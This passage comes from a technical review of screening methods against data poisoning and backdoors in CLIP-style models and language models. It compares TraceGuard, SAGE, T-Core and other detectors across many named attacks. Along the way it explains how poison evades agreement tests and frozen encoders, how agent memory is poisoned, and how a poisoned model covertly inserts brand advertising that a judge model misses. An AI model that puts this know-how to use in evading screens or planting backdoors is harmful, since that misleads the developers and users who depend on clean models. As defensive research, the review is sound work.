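| BadCLIP | 97.7% | 94.9% | 31.0% |
| Patch Backdoor | 97.4% | 98.4% | 31.0% |
| VL-Trojan | 96.6% | 86.2% | 16.2% |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 93.7% | 93.8% | 31.1% |
| BadCLIP++ | 26.3% | 89.7% | 31.0% |
| PoisonedEncoder | 18.2% | 35.4% | 24.0% |
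| BadSem | 13.2% | 32.4% | 10.7% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | 9.1% | 74.7% | 65.5% |
| Concept-Guided Backdoor | 7.9% | 14.8% | 10.0% |
| CBV | 7.6% | 8.0% | 10.6% |
| TrojVLM | 6.6% | 18.4% | 20.1% |
| BadMLLM | 6.5% | 11.6% | 7.8% |
| CorruptEncoder | 6.5% | 50.6% | 20.0% |
| TokenSwap | 6.3% | 18.9% | 15.8% |
| C² Attack | 1.1% | 18.3% | 25.2% |
| Shadowcast | 0.0% | 14.0% | 23.4% |
| MP-Nav | 0.0% | 0.0% | 23.4% |

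CLIPScore's detection rate on almost every one of these attacks was far from its average. It found over 93% of the poison in six attacks, but an average of only 8.4% in the other 13. It also discarded about 5% of the clean data, so on average it did little better on those 13 than discarding examples at random.

The split largely depends on what the attacker did to the text. Patch Backdoor and Targeted Poisoning attach captions about one thing to pictures of another, a mismatch that CLIP can measure. Shadowcast and MP-Nav also link one concept to another, but they pair each poisoned picture with a caption that plausibly fits it. Concept-Guided Backdoor uses something already present in ordinary photographs as the trigger and teaches the model to add a chosen phrase to its caption. Apart from that phrase, the poisoned captions are accurate, so they still resemble their pictures.

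VDC's recall can mislead without its false positive rate. It found 74.7% of the poison in Text-Guided Backdoor, but it also discarded 65.5% of the clean data. On Targeted Poisoning, it removed poisoned and clean examples at nearly the same rate. On five attacks, including Shadowcast and MP-Nav, it was more likely to remove clean examples than poisoned ones, so filtering slightly raised the share of poison in the remaining data. VDC did better on BadCLIP++, where it caught 89.7% of the poison and CLIPScore missed most of it, but VDC also discarded 31% of the clean data.

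Those losses are far above the 1.6% to 4.1% that Zhu and colleagues reported. The difference is partly due to the data. VDC discarded about 31% of clean examples from a collection of web captions, which often mention things a viewer could not confirm from the image, and about 10% from COCO, whose captions people wrote for the pictures. But the difference also appears on CIFAR-10, where Zhu and colleagues lost 2.8% of the clean pictures and Li and colleagues lost 24% to 25%. The two set-ups must have differed in some important way, and VDC may be better than the newer comparison suggests.

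In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues tested whether stronger poison matches its captions less well. They made weak, intermediate and full-strength versions of five attacks without changing the amount of poison. Shadowcast's success rate rose from 10% to 97%, yet a CLIP threshold that discarded 5% of clean examples caught only 2% of the full-strength poison. It caught no more than 13% for any of the five attacks. In these attacks, how well the images matched their captions had little to do with how much the poison changed the model.

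The results conflict for BadCLIP, one of the five attacks. CLIP similarity caught 2% of its poison in this experiment but 97.7% in the main comparison, at a lower false positive rate. The two versions of the attack may have used different captions. Until someone explains the gap, the BadCLIP results are poor evidence for or against agreement tests.

As with TraceGuard, high recall on ToxicTextCLIP did not guarantee a safe model. CLIPScore and VDC each removed almost 94% of the poison. Filtering with CLIPScore before training lowered the attack success rate by 46 percentage points, but filtering with VDC did not lower it.

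## Comparing each example with the rest of the dataset

An agreement test compares a picture only with its own label or caption, so it cannot catch poison in which the two match. A screen can also compare each example with the rest of the dataset. It places every example in the feature space of a frozen encoder, a pre-trained network that receives no further training, and checks whether the example's label or caption resembles those of its neighbours. If an attacker alters a photograph of a speed-limit sign until its features resemble those of a stop sign, the caption "a speed limit sign" is still correct, but most of the nearest pictures will have captions about stop signs.

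### Neighbours' labels and class averages

Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, compare each picture with the *k* training pictures whose features are most similar. Their screen removes the picture if its label is not the most common one among those *k*. They tested it on CIFAR-10 against two clean-label attacks. Against feature collision, the feature-matching attack described earlier, the screen removed 799 of 800 poisoned pictures and 0.6% of the clean ones. In the convex polytope attack, the poisoned pictures surround the target in feature space. The screen removed all 510 of them and 4.3% of the clean pictures.

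The vote fails when poisoned pictures outnumber the clean ones around them. Peri and colleagues expected it to work if *k* was more than twice the number of poisoned pictures, and they never used more than 50 at a time. In *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024) poisoned 70 pictures, or 14%, of a 500-picture dataset with only 50 pictures per class. Even after Deep k-NN screening, an improved polytope attack succeeded 66% of the time on average, and gradient matching, the method from *Witches' Brew*, succeeded 48% of the time.

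De Gaspari and colleagues compared each picture with whole classes instead. They recorded the mean and variance of the encoder's activity at many layers and joined them into a "characteristic vector". Their screen removes a picture if its vector is closer to the average for another class than to the average for its own class. In the same tests, the three attacks had average success rates between 2.9% and 4.2%, and the trained models lost almost no accuracy.

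In both papers, the defender's encoder is also the pre-trained part of the model being trained, so neither paper tests an independent public model. De Gaspari and colleagues assume that the attacker knows this encoder, and the attacker in Peri and colleagues' feature collision test knew it too. In their convex polytope test, the attacker crafted the poison on other networks, and its traces carried over to an encoder the attacker had not seen. But all these networks had learned from the same 48,000 pictures, which probably made the transfer easier than it would be for a public model trained on different data.

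### What TraceGuard measures

TraceGuard (Li et al., September 2026) is designed for a black-box defender and uses the frozen encoders of a public version of CLIP.

Free-form captions rule out a simple vote, so TraceGuard averages similarities instead. It calls the result neighbour support:

*S*(*i*) = (1/*k*) Σ *t*ᵢ · *t*ⱼ

The sum runs over the *k* examples *j* whose pictures are most similar to picture *i*. Each *t* is a caption's feature vector, scaled to length 1 so that the dot product is the cosine similarity. A low value means similar pictures have different captions. TraceGuard uses *k* = 10, but the table shows the calculation with *k* = 2 and five invented pairs. Pair 4 is the poisoned photograph of a speed-limit sign with the features of a stop sign, and the other four are clean.

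| Pair | Caption | Nearest two pictures | Similarity to their captions | Neighbour support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a stop sign by a road | 2 and 3 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 2 | a stop sign on a pole | 1 and 3 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 3 | a stop sign in the snow | 1 and 2 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 4 (poisoned) | a speed limit sign on a pole | 1 and 2 | 0.3, 0.4 | 0.35 |
| 5 | a speed limit sign by a road | 4 and 1 | 0.9, 0.4 | 0.65 |

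The poisoned pair has the lowest support, as it should. But TraceGuard also works in the other direction, finding the nearest captions and averaging the similarity of their pictures. The captions nearest to caption 4 belong to pairs 5 and 2. If picture 4 has similarities of 0.5 and 0.8 to their pictures, pair 4's support is 0.65. The captions nearest to caption 5 belong to pairs 4 and 1, and picture similarities of 0.5 and 0.4 give a support of 0.45. Pair 5 is clean but has less support in this direction than the poisoned pair 4, because the dataset has no other ordinary photograph of a speed-limit sign. Without pair 4, pair 5 would also have low support in the first direction. Its nearest pictures would both be stop signs, with caption similarities of 0.4 and 0.3, so its support would be 0.35, the same as the poisoned pair's.

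Rare clean examples are therefore a problem for any screen of this kind. TraceGuard adds four more features, partly to tell them apart from poison:

- *Image-text support gap* is the drop in similarity between an example's pictures and captions for the same neighbours. Picture 4 has a similarity of 0.8 to its two nearest pictures, but its caption support is 0.35, so the gap is 0.45. TraceGuard takes the larger gap of the two directions, which for pair 5 is 0.20, so this feature does rank the poison as more suspicious.
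- *Neighbour disagreement* compares two short walks through the dataset. One goes from an example to those with similar pictures, and from there to those with similar captions. The other takes the same two steps in the opposite order. The feature is large if the walks tend to end at different examples.
- *Text-span frequency* is the share of the dataset that contains the most common short phrase in an example's caption. An attacker who repeats a target phrase raises it, but so do stock phrases in ordinary captions.
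- *Text-span erasure gain* is the largest rise in caption support from deleting one phrase. Without "speed limit", caption 4 reads "a sign on a pole", which is closer to the captions of stop signs. If its support rises from 0.35 to 0.65, the gain is 0.30.

Li and colleagues chose these features because poison that pushes training in a common direction should either repeat something or connect pictures and captions that aren't connected in clean data. They tested each feature alone on five attacks, with a cut-off that discarded 5% of clean examples, and found none that would be enough as a screen. Neighbour disagreement caught 90% of the poison from Shadowcast and 75% from MP-Nav. Text-span frequency caught all the poison from Text-Guided Backdoor and 58% from Concept-Guided Backdoor, but only 2% from Shadowcast, whose captions repeated phrases less than clean ones did. The best feature for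 BadCLIP caught 28%.

### How TraceGuard decides how much to remove

The six features have different scales, so TraceGuard converts each into a ranking. A plain average of the ranks could hide an attack that stands out on only one feature. Li and colleagues therefore build five rankings:

1. the two directions of neighbour support, combined so that examples with low support in both rank highest
2. neighbour disagreement alone
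3. the higher of an example's percentiles for erasure gain and text-span frequency
4. the higher of its percentiles for erasure gain and support gap
5. its highest percentile on any of the six features

For each example, the screen then counts how many of the five rankings place it in their top 10%. It uses the ranking whose top examples have the highest counts, with some extra conditions for the rankings based on text.

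To decide how far down that ranking to cut, it tries eleven fractions *p* of the dataset, from 1% to 70%. For each it computes the contrast *c*, which is the average count above the cut minus the average count below it. Among cuts with a contrast of at least 1, it picks the one with the highest value of

*p* × (*c* − 2)

Suppose the contrast is 3.5 at a 5% cut, 2.8 at 10% and 1.9 at 20%. The corresponding values are 0.075, 0.080 and −0.020, so the screen cuts at 10%, where the value is highest. The calculation doesn't use the poison rate.

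Because of how the formula works, this step will rarely select more than 20% of a dataset, however much poison the dataset contains. Each of the five rankings has a tenth of the dataset in its top 10%, so the average count per example is 0.5. At a cut of 30%, the contrast can therefore be at most 0.5/0.3, or about 1.7, which makes the formula's value negative.

The selection is provisional. If a phrase recurs in it but is rare in the dataset as a whole, TraceGuard forms an alternative set from all examples that contain the phrase, whatever their rank. It can also use several rare phrases together. If no phrase qualifies, TraceGuard looks for a small group at the top of a ranking whose raw feature values are far more extreme than those of the examples just below it. Finally, it removes the alternative set with the greatest contrast, or the provisional selection if no alternative qualifies.

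### Results against 19 attacks

TraceGuard's recall averaged 98.4% over the 19 attacks and never fell below 90%. Its false positive rate averaged 5.4% and ranged from zero to 16.2%. For models trained on the filtered data, the attack measure, usually the attack success rate, was at most 1% for 13 attacks and at most 10% for 17. The other two attacks were TokenSwap, at 39.2%, and ToxicTextCLIP, at 94.0%.

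Some of the low attack success rates can't be credited to the screen, because CBV succeeded only 4.4% of the time without any defence and CorruptEncoder almost never did. CorruptEncoder and PoisonedEncoder were also designed to poison pictures without captions. Li and colleagues added class names as captions so that TraceGuard could process them, and the screen may have benefited from this text, which the attacker did not write. They used the same settings for all 19 attacks, which is a strength, but they don't report testing the screen on attacks held back until the settings were final.

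Removing any data at all might weaken an attack, so as a control for three attacks, they removed the same number of examples as TraceGuard did, but chose them either at random or by conventional scores for image-caption similarity and crowding in feature space. The table shows attack success rates averaged over three training runs.

| Removed before training | Text-Guided Backdoor | BadCLIP | BadCLIP++ |
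|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.4% | 67.2% | 88.7% |
| Random examples | 28.4% | 57.5% | 88.8% |
| Highest conventional scores | 26.8% | 62.0% | 87.9% |
| TraceGuard's selection | 1.6% | 0.06% | 4.2% |
| All the poison, nothing else | 1.3% | 0.06% | 5.6% |

This is the paper's best evidence that TraceGuard finds the examples that matter. Its selection worked about as well as one made with perfect knowledge of the poison, while the other selections of the same size had very little effect.

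Li and colleagues disabled parts of the method and tested the resulting versions on five attacks, with one training run each. With the full method, the attacks succeeded at most 3.2% of the time. Success rates were between 59% and 100% when a fixed 5% of the data was removed, and between 24% and 100% when the six ranks were averaged and the same number of examples was removed as in the full method. Without neighbour support, or without the two text features, every attack succeeded at least a third of the time.

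The final refinement step proved important. On MP-Nav, the provisional selection contained 5% of the poison and 20.1% of the clean data, which is worse than choosing at random. The final selection contained all the poison and 4.4% of the clean data. On Concept-Guided Backdoor, refinement raised recall from 13.5% to 100% and lowered the false positive rate from 15.1% to zero. In these cases the ranking supplied only a starting point, and refinement identified most of the poison from a shared phrase or a sharp gap in the values.

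That approach is weaker when a dataset contains several attacks, because TraceGuard removes one set of examples and does not merge alternative sets. Li and colleagues mixed four attacks in one dataset of 100,000 pairs. TraceGuard caught at least 90% of the poison from three of them but under 1% from BadCLIP++. When only BadCLIP++ and Patch Backdoor were present, it caught all of the BadCLIP++ poison but only 4.7% of the Patch Backdoor poison.

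Some filtered models became worse at their ordinary task, with clean performance falling by 18.8 points on Shadowcast and 14.2 on MP-Nav. Li and colleagues ruled out the loss of clean data as the main cause, because removing only the poison lowered performance just as much. The poisoned examples had apparently also taught the model something useful.

The screening requires a moderate amount of computation. Encoding, scoring and selecting from the largest dataset, which has about 590,000 pairs, took roughly three to four hours, not counting any training. If the time grew in proportion to the number of pairs, a collection the size of LAION-400M would take about three months or more on the same hardware.

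### Why high recall may not stop an attack

TraceGuard failed most clearly against ToxicTextCLIP. It removed 91.3% of the poison, but the attack success rate rose from 93.1% to 94.0%. The attacker may have planted far more poison than necessary, so the remaining 8.7% was still enough.

Alternatively, the missed examples may have been unusually effective. Although their recall was nearly equal, CLIPScore filtering weakened this attack and VDC did not, so it seems to matter which examples remain. Separating the two explanations would require comparing a model trained on a random 8.7% of the poison with one trained on the 8.7% that TraceGuard missed, a test that Li and colleagues do not report.

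Discarding clean data may also help the attacker. In a separate control, the attack succeeded 81.2% of the time when Li and colleagues removed nothing. The rate was 91.7% when they removed everything TraceGuard selected, including its false positives, and 94.4% when they removed only random clean examples. Fewer clean captions may mean less training that counteracts the attack. But each figure comes from a single run, and runs can differ a lot. For example, TokenSwap succeeded 39.2% of the time after filtering in the main comparison, but only 6.3% of the time in a later control.

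A filter can also stop an attack completely while finding little of the poison. CLIPScore filtering caught 18.2% of the poison from PoisonedEncoder, and the attack success rate fell from 100% to zero. A detector based on local density found 4.3% of the poison from TrojVLM, yet lowered the success rate by 69.9 points, as much as TraceGuard did by finding all of it. These attacks may have had barely enough poison to work, or they may have depended so heavily on chance in training that removing almost anything could have changed the outcome. The main comparison does not include the spread across repeated runs, so it cannot show which explanation is correct.

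A researcher can resolve the uncertainty by training a model and testing it for the planted behaviour. A black-box defender doesn't know what to test for, so they have to rely on recall measured on other people's attacks.

### Datasets that contain no poison

TraceGuard always removes some of the dataset. If no cut has enough contrast, it removes the smallest fraction it tries, which is 1%. It removed more than that from clean data, taking 5% of CC3M (a collection of web captions), 10% of the COCO training set, 5% of the COCO validation set and 20% of a mixture. These figures almost exactly match fractions it tries, so it probably stopped at the provisional selection each time, without finding a shared phrase or a sharp gap.

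An example's score depends heavily on the rest of the dataset. TraceGuard removed 41% of CC3M's examples when it screened the mixture, but only 5% when it screened CC3M alone. Web captions are messier than captions written for a dataset and look suspicious when mixed with them. Agreement among several features did not protect clean data either. TraceGuard removed 43% of the CC3M examples that were in the top 10% for at least three of the six features.

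A trainer who combines data from many sources could avoid some of this loss by screening each source separately. But if an attacker controlled most of one source, the poisoned examples in it would be compared mainly with other poison.

### What a few verified examples add

Much of TraceGuard's method exists because the defender has never seen any of the poison. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, October 2026) instead assumes that an expert has already inspected 22 training pictures and confirmed that 20 are clean (two from each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10) and two are poisoned.

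SAGE compares every other picture with these 22, using an encoder that Han and colleagues trained on a different dataset, CIFAR-100. The score is a weighted average:

*score*(*i*) = Σ *w*ᵢⱼ *g*ⱼ / Σ *w*ᵢⱼ, with *w*ᵢⱼ = exp(*τ* × similarity of *i* and *j*)

Here *j* runs over the verified reference pictures, *g* is 1 for a poisoned reference and 0 for a clean one, and *τ* sets how strongly the closest references dominate the score. SAGE removes pictures that score at least 0.5. Since clean references outnumber poisoned ones ten to one, a picture reaches that score only if each poisoned reference gets about ten times the weight of a clean one. If *τ* is 13, the picture must be about 0.18 more similar to the poisoned references than to the clean ones, because exp(13 × 0.18) is slightly more than 10.

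Han and colleagues planted 500 poisoned pictures among the 50,000 in CIFAR-10, using feature collision, an improved polytope attack and gradient matching, each at three strengths. For each attack and strength, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 on average and removed no more than 2% of the dataset. Between 35% and 51% of the pictures it removed were clean. After the removal, no attack succeeded more than 5% of the time. Deep k-NN found between 4% and 44% of the poison in the same tests.

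The fall in attack success is harder to interpret for gradient matching. Undefended models were about 95% accurate, but those trained after Deep k-NN screening were only about 90% accurate, even though the screening removed only around 0.5% of the pictures. Removing so few pictures should not lower accuracy by five percentage points, so the defended models probably differed from the undefended ones in some other way, which may also have weakened the attack.

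SAGE was less effective against backdoors. It cut the success rate of Narcissus, a clean-label backdoor attack, from 91% to 13%, and those of three versions of another attack, Wicked Oddities, from about 90% to 94% down to 27% to 46%. On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, SAGE found only half of the poison, but the polytope attack's success rate fell from 30% to 10%. That is a drop from six successes to two in 20 trials, so chance could explain much of it.

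The verified examples show what this particular poison looks like in feature space and provide a natural cut-off, so the screen does not need to estimate how much to remove. TraceGuard has to infer both. If the expert found no poison, every score would be zero and SAGE would remove nothing, which is the right result for a clean dataset. SAGE also works better when the clean references cover every class. When Han and colleagues picked them at random instead of taking two from each class, SAGE wrongly removed 1,500 to 2,200 pictures instead of about 200, and needed around five poisoned references to find most of the poison.

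Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, also use known examples, but they train classifiers on 100 to 500 of them. Their "poison" is pictures altered to fool an existing model, not to plant a behaviour in a new one.

Before SAGE can run, an expert has to find two poisoned pictures. If 1% of the data is poisoned, a perfect inspector would need to examine about 200 random pictures to find them. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional annotators missed over 86% of the poison in attacks of this kind. Annotators with that miss rate would need to examine at least 1,400 pictures. If 250 examples in a million are poisoned, a perfect inspector would need to examine about 8,000 and those annotators over 57,000. An investigation into a model that has already misbehaved might turn up poisoned examples much faster. SAGE could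 then clean the data for the next training run, but not for the one that produced that model.

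## How the choice of public model changes what is caught

TraceGuard's 98.4% average recall depends on its screening model, OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32. When Li and colleagues replaced it with SigLIP, a similar public model from Google, without changing the settings, average recall over the same 19 attacks fell to 28.1%. A public model can be a bad choice if it never learned the poison, contains a backdoor of its own, or has features that do not separate a particular attack from clean data.

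### Some poison shows up only after a model learns it

In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) look for poisoned pictures in sparse regions of a CLIP model's feature space. A trigger links otherwise unrelated pictures to the same caption, and a model that learns the link places them close together and away from clean pictures. If 0.01% of the data is poisoned, a poisoned picture has a 90% chance of being the only one in a random batch of 1,024, in which case its nearest neighbours in the batch are distant clean pictures.

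One of their scores, the simplified local outlier factor, measures this isolation:

*score*(*q*) = (1/*k*) Σ *d*(*q*) / *d*(*o*)

Here *o* runs over the *k* nearest neighbours of picture *q*, and *d* is the distance from a picture to its own *k*-th nearest neighbour. Huang and colleagues use *k* = 16. If *d* is 0.9 for a picture and 0.3 for each of its neighbours, the picture scores 3. A picture in an evenly filled region scores about 1.

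Huang and colleagues take the features from a CLIP model that they first train on the suspect data, so their method does not use an independent public model. They report that the detector can clean a dataset of millions of image-text pairs in 15 minutes on four GPUs, but that excludes training the CLIP model, which takes about 100 GPU-hours.

With a ResNet-50 image encoder, the score's AUC was between 0.97 and 1.00 on all ten attacks tested. After the 10% of examples that looked most isolated on a related score were removed and the model was retrained, seven of nine attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time, and the other two succeeded 9.6% and 15.0% of the time.

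Results were worse with another image encoder, ViT-B/16, especially on a clean-label attack, where the AUC was only 0.71. That attack succeeded 95% of the time against the ResNet-50 model but 19% against the ViT-B/16 model, which fits the idea that a model can only expose poison it has learned. But an attack that slightly warps pictures had an AUC of 0.97 on ViT-B/16 even though it succeeded only 12% of the time, so poison can apparently change a model's features without reliably changing its answers.

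In the 2026 comparison of 19 attacks, the same detector found an average of 7.4% of the poison and discarded 3.8% of the clean data, not much better than chance. These results differ most from Huang and colleagues' own on patch triggers. In their tests with ResNet-50, Huang and colleagues could catch 95% of that poison while flagging 0.25% of clean examples. Li and colleagues caught 4.8% of it while discarding 5.0% of clean examples.

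Li and colleagues do not name the encoder they used for this detector. A frozen public encoder would explain the gap, because it would never have learned the poison, but they specify one, ViT-B/32, only for TraceGuard. For the detector here, they say only that they followed official implementations and recommended configurations where these existed, and the published method begins by training on the suspect data.

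A separate experiment by Li and colleagues gives some indirect support for the frozen-encoder explanation. They scored pictures by the density of their neighbourhoods, probably using that same encoder. A cut-off that discarded 5% of clean examples caught 3% to 7% of the poison from four of the five attacks, but 75% from MP-Nav, which draws its pictures from one visual neighbourhood.

Other differences could also matter. Li and colleagues used 100,000 pairs from CC3M for several attacks, while Huang and colleagues had 2.3 million, and most of the 19 attacks were not in the original tests. The detector removed nothing on three attacks, which suggests a problem with the cut-off, but excluding those three raises average recall only to 8.8%. Running the detector on the same corpus with both kinds of encoder would show whether the encoder explains the difference in results.

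*Secure Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provides clearer evidence that freezing an encoder can hide poison. It considers a user who downloads an encoder, keeps it fixed and trains only a small classifier on its features. In one test the encoder was clean, but a fifth of the pictures in one CIFAR-10 class were poisoned with either a patch (BadNets) or a faint overlaid image (Blended). The table shows how well six existing detectors did and how often the attack still worked after each had cleaned the data.

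| Detector | BadNets recall | BadNets success afterwards | Blended recall | Blended success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.2% | – | 89.1% |
| STRIP | 6.1% | 87.2% | 6.0% | 83.0% |
| Activation clustering | 71.9% | 76.0% | 0.0% | 82.5% |
| Spectral signatures | 49.8% | 59.2% | 64.5% | 39.2% |
| SPECTRE | 22.2% | 74.8% | 29.4% | 68.6% |
| Confusion training | 0.0% | 92.2% | 0.0% | 89.1% |
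| ASSET | 32.2% | 64.7% | 22.9% | 87.1% |

Spectral signatures and SPECTRE also discarded 37% to 38% of the clean data, so SPECTRE was more likely to remove a clean picture than a poisoned one. Confusion training and ASSET did badly even though Zhang and colleagues gave them 1,000 verified clean examples.

When Zhang and colleagues trained the whole network on the poisoned data, the poisoned pictures formed a clearly separate group in its features. When they trained only the small classifier, the boundary blurred or vanished. The classifier can do little more than rescale and recombine the frozen encoder's features, and nothing in the encoder's training would have made it emphasize the trigger.

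Despite these results, screening with a frozen encoder can still work. Deep k-NN worked with one because the attackers had deliberately changed the pictures' features, and TraceGuard checks for odd relations between pictures and captions instead of a separate cluster of pictures. The encoder in this test was also a small network trained on STL-10, a modest image collection, and a model like CLIP might represent the trigger more distinctly.

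### A public model can have a backdoor of its own

Learning the poison can also make a screening model worse. When Huang and colleagues ran their detector on the original CC3M data, without adding any poison, some of the most isolated pictures looked alike and had the same caption, "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon." There were 798 of them, about 0.03% of the dataset.

Huang and colleagues suspected that these pictures acted as an accidental backdoor. They searched for a pattern that would make their own CC3M model match any picture to that caption, and found one that resembled the cake. It worked on 92.4% of ImageNet test pictures. They ran the same search on a ResNet-50 model from OpenCLIP, a project that trains and releases public versions of CLIP, and found a pattern that worked on 98.9%.

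An optimised pattern can sometimes fool a model that has no backdoor, so the researchers repeated the search on their own model with a caption about a great white shark. Two attempts produced patterns that worked 45% and 13% of the time. This favours the backdoor explanation, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the cake search started from a picture of the cake, while the shark searches started from random values.

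The OpenCLIP model was trained on CC12M, a larger collection of web captions. Two models from different developers, trained on different datasets, therefore had much the same flaw. A screening model that the attacker did not use may still contain the attacker's pattern, or an accidental one that an attacker could exploit.

Poison that paired the cake pattern with the cake caption would probably pass an agreement test with such a model, whatever else the picture showed. Huang and colleagues did not test this, but their density detector found the poisoned pictures using a model that had trained on them. The same contamination could therefore defeat an agreement test and help a density detector.

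Attackers could also create the problem deliberately. *BackdoorIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting triggers in the inputs to pre-trained image encoders, describes how an attacker can publish a compromised encoder or poison the web data that other people train their encoders on. Either way, the encoder behaves normally on clean inputs.

Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers on clean data, using encoders that two attacks, BadEncoder and DRUPE, had compromised. The attacks still succeeded between 80% and 99.6% of the time. Even perfect data screening therefore does not protect a model that starts from a poisoned encoder. A separate screening model cannot pass on its backdoor this way, because it never becomes part of the trained model, but it can let poisoned data through.

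Their remedy, called T-Core, assumes that both the encoder and the data may be poisoned. Instead of trying to find all the poison, it starts from a few examples that are very likely to be clean:

1. In each class, T-Core considers only examples that belong to the largest cluster at several layers of the network. From these it picks the ones whose nearest neighbours change least from layer to layer, up to 1% of the class.
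2. It trains the classifier on wrong labels for the trusted examples and the given labels for the rest. This disrupts what the classifier has learned about clean pictures, so the examples with the highest loss are nearly all clean, and T-Core adds them to the trusted set.
3. It uses the trusted set to identify which of the encoder's channels, the units that detect particular features, help with the clean task. It keeps about 90% of them and resets the others.
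4. It trains the classifier and the reset channels on the trusted set, gradually adding more examples until the set contains 90% of the data.

The first step picked only clean examples in 212 of 225 tests. With the full procedure, attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time whether the poison was in the encoder, in the data, or in both with the same trigger.

T-Core needs a fixed list of classes and relies on most of each class being clean, so it doesn't transfer directly to web captions. It also trains on the suspect data repeatedly, which a screen is supposed to avoid. Its first step might still supply the clean reference pictures that a screen such as SAGE uses, but not the poisoned ones.

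### The same screen with five encoders

Even an uncompromised public model can miss poison that a very similar model would expose. Li and colleagues ran TraceGuard on all 19 attacks with four other encoders, recomputing every feature but keeping the same filtering settings. The averages and counts in the table come from their results for the individual attacks.

| | CLIP ViT-B/32 (default) | CLIP RN50 | CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | SigLIP Base |
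|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average recall | 98.4% | 67.4% | 72.4% | 63.3% | 28.1% |
| Average false positive rate | 5.4% | 5.3% | 6.4% | 12.7% | 9.1% |
| Attacks with at least 90% recall | 19 | 11 | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| Recall on BadCLIP++ | 100% | 100% | 1.0% | 61.7% | 10.3% |
| Recall on C² Attack | 99.6% | 0.0% | 99.6% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| Recall on Shadowcast | 100% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Recall on MM-Poison | 99.5% | 8.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |

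Neither training data nor architecture alone explains these differences. CLIP ViT-B/16 was trained on the same data as the default and differs mainly in using smaller image patches, yet it missed nearly all the poison from BadCLIP++ and Shadowcast. OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, which has the default's architecture but different training data, caught all the poison from Shadowcast but missed most of it from C² Attack.

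With OpenCLIP, TraceGuard found all the poison from Shadowcast and MP-Nav, but it also discarded 50% of the clean data in the first case and 53% in the second.

The default encoder may lead partly because Li and colleagues chose the settings with it in mind. Retuning the screen for each encoder might recover some of the lost recall, but a defender with no labelled poison has nothing to tune it on. The jumps between 0% and 100% also suggest that small changes in the features can make TraceGuard's final step select a completely different set of examples.

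TraceGuard had 100% recall on three attacks, CorruptEncoder, TrojVLM and VL-Trojan, with every encoder. The false positive rates were also identical across encoders to two decimal places, so TraceGuard probably removed the same examples each time. It may have matched a phrase in the captions, which doesn't depend on the encoder once the phrase has been chosen. The perfect recall therefore may not show that the attacks' traces carry over from one model to another.

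The choice of text encoder can matter just as much. *MEMSAD* (2026) presents a detector for poison in the stored memory of AI agents, not in training data, and compares six text encoders on a memory of 1,000 entries. With every encoder, the detector found all the poison from the AgentPoison attack and at least 80% of the poison from MINJA. It found all the poison from a third attack, InjecMEM, when it used the encoder E5-Base, but none when it used Para-MiniLM.

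### Would several screening models do better?

If encoders miss different attacks, a defender could run several and combine the results. Li and colleagues tested each encoder separately, but their figures imply limits on what combining the four alternatives could achieve.

Removing every example flagged by at least one of the four encoders would catch at least 93.6% of the poison on average, compared with 72.4% for the best single alternative. It would also remove between 15.5% and 33.5% of the clean data, depending on how much the encoders' false positives overlap. In a corpus of a million examples with 250 poisoned, that is at least about 155,000 clean examples.

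Removing only the examples that all four encoders flag would discard no more than 4.4% of the clean data, but it would catch at most 21.4% of the poison. A rule that required two or three votes would fall somewhere in between, but working out its performance requires knowing which examples each encoder flagged.

Averaging the encoders' rankings is another option, but it could hide a strong signal from one encoder if the others give weak ones. Li and colleagues saw a similar effect when they averaged TraceGuard's six features.

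Using more models helps only if they miss different poison. All four alternatives did badly on MM-Poison, and even together they could have found at most 12.7% of it. RN50 and ViT-B/16, both from OpenAI, missed almost all the poison from Shadowcast and all of it from MP-Nav. The birthday-cake pattern suggests that models from different developers can also share a weakness.

Direct evidence on combining screening models is scarce. Gupta and Passerone combine several detectors and report better detection than earlier methods, but not for poison that plants a behaviour.

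A defender could compare encoders, alone or in combination, by adding known poison to a copy of the data and checking how much of it each one detects. For a dataset of 590,000 pairs, running TraceGuard with four encoders would take roughly 13 to 16 hours on the hardware Li and colleagues used. However, the test would favour encoders that detect known attacks, and BadCLIP++ and C² Attack show that an encoder that does well on one attack can do badly on another.

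## Screening text with a language model other than the one being trained

Fine-tuning data for a language model usually consists of instructions paired with responses. A defender can score each pair with a public language model by asking the model to judge it, measuring how well the model predicts its words, or calculating how training on the pair would change the model. Researchers have tested some of these scores with a model unrelated to the one being trained, but others only with the trained model itself.

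### Asking for a verdict

A language-model judge works well when the harm is obvious from the text. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned the public model OLMo 3 7B on career advice, half of it good and half bad. WildGuard, a separate public classifier that rates requests and answers for harmfulness, distinguished the good advice from the bad with an AUC of 0.9998.

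A planted example can also look harmless. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) describes an attack that teaches a model to insert advertisements for an invented brand into summaries of product reviews. When 0.75% of the training data was poisoned, the model did so in more than 80% of these summaries. The trained model was Google's Gemma2-9B. An independent judge, Qwen2-32B from a different developer, rated each example for bias from 1 to 10 without being told which bias to look for. It gave the poisoned examples low scores, distributed like those of clean examples. The clean examples came from other tasks, such as summarising news, so the test doesn't show how the judge would rate honest summaries of product reviews.

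An advertisement in one product summary is unremarkable. It becomes suspicious when the same brand keeps appearing across summaries, but a judge that reads one example at a time can't detect the repetition. Some traits leave no trace in any single example.

The judge's results also depend on its instructions. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) distinguishes a basic defender, who only suspects that somebody has poisoned the data, from an "oracle" defender, who knows the attack and its target. A black-box defender knows only as much as the basic defender, so good results from an oracle judge are weak evidence of what that defender could achieve.

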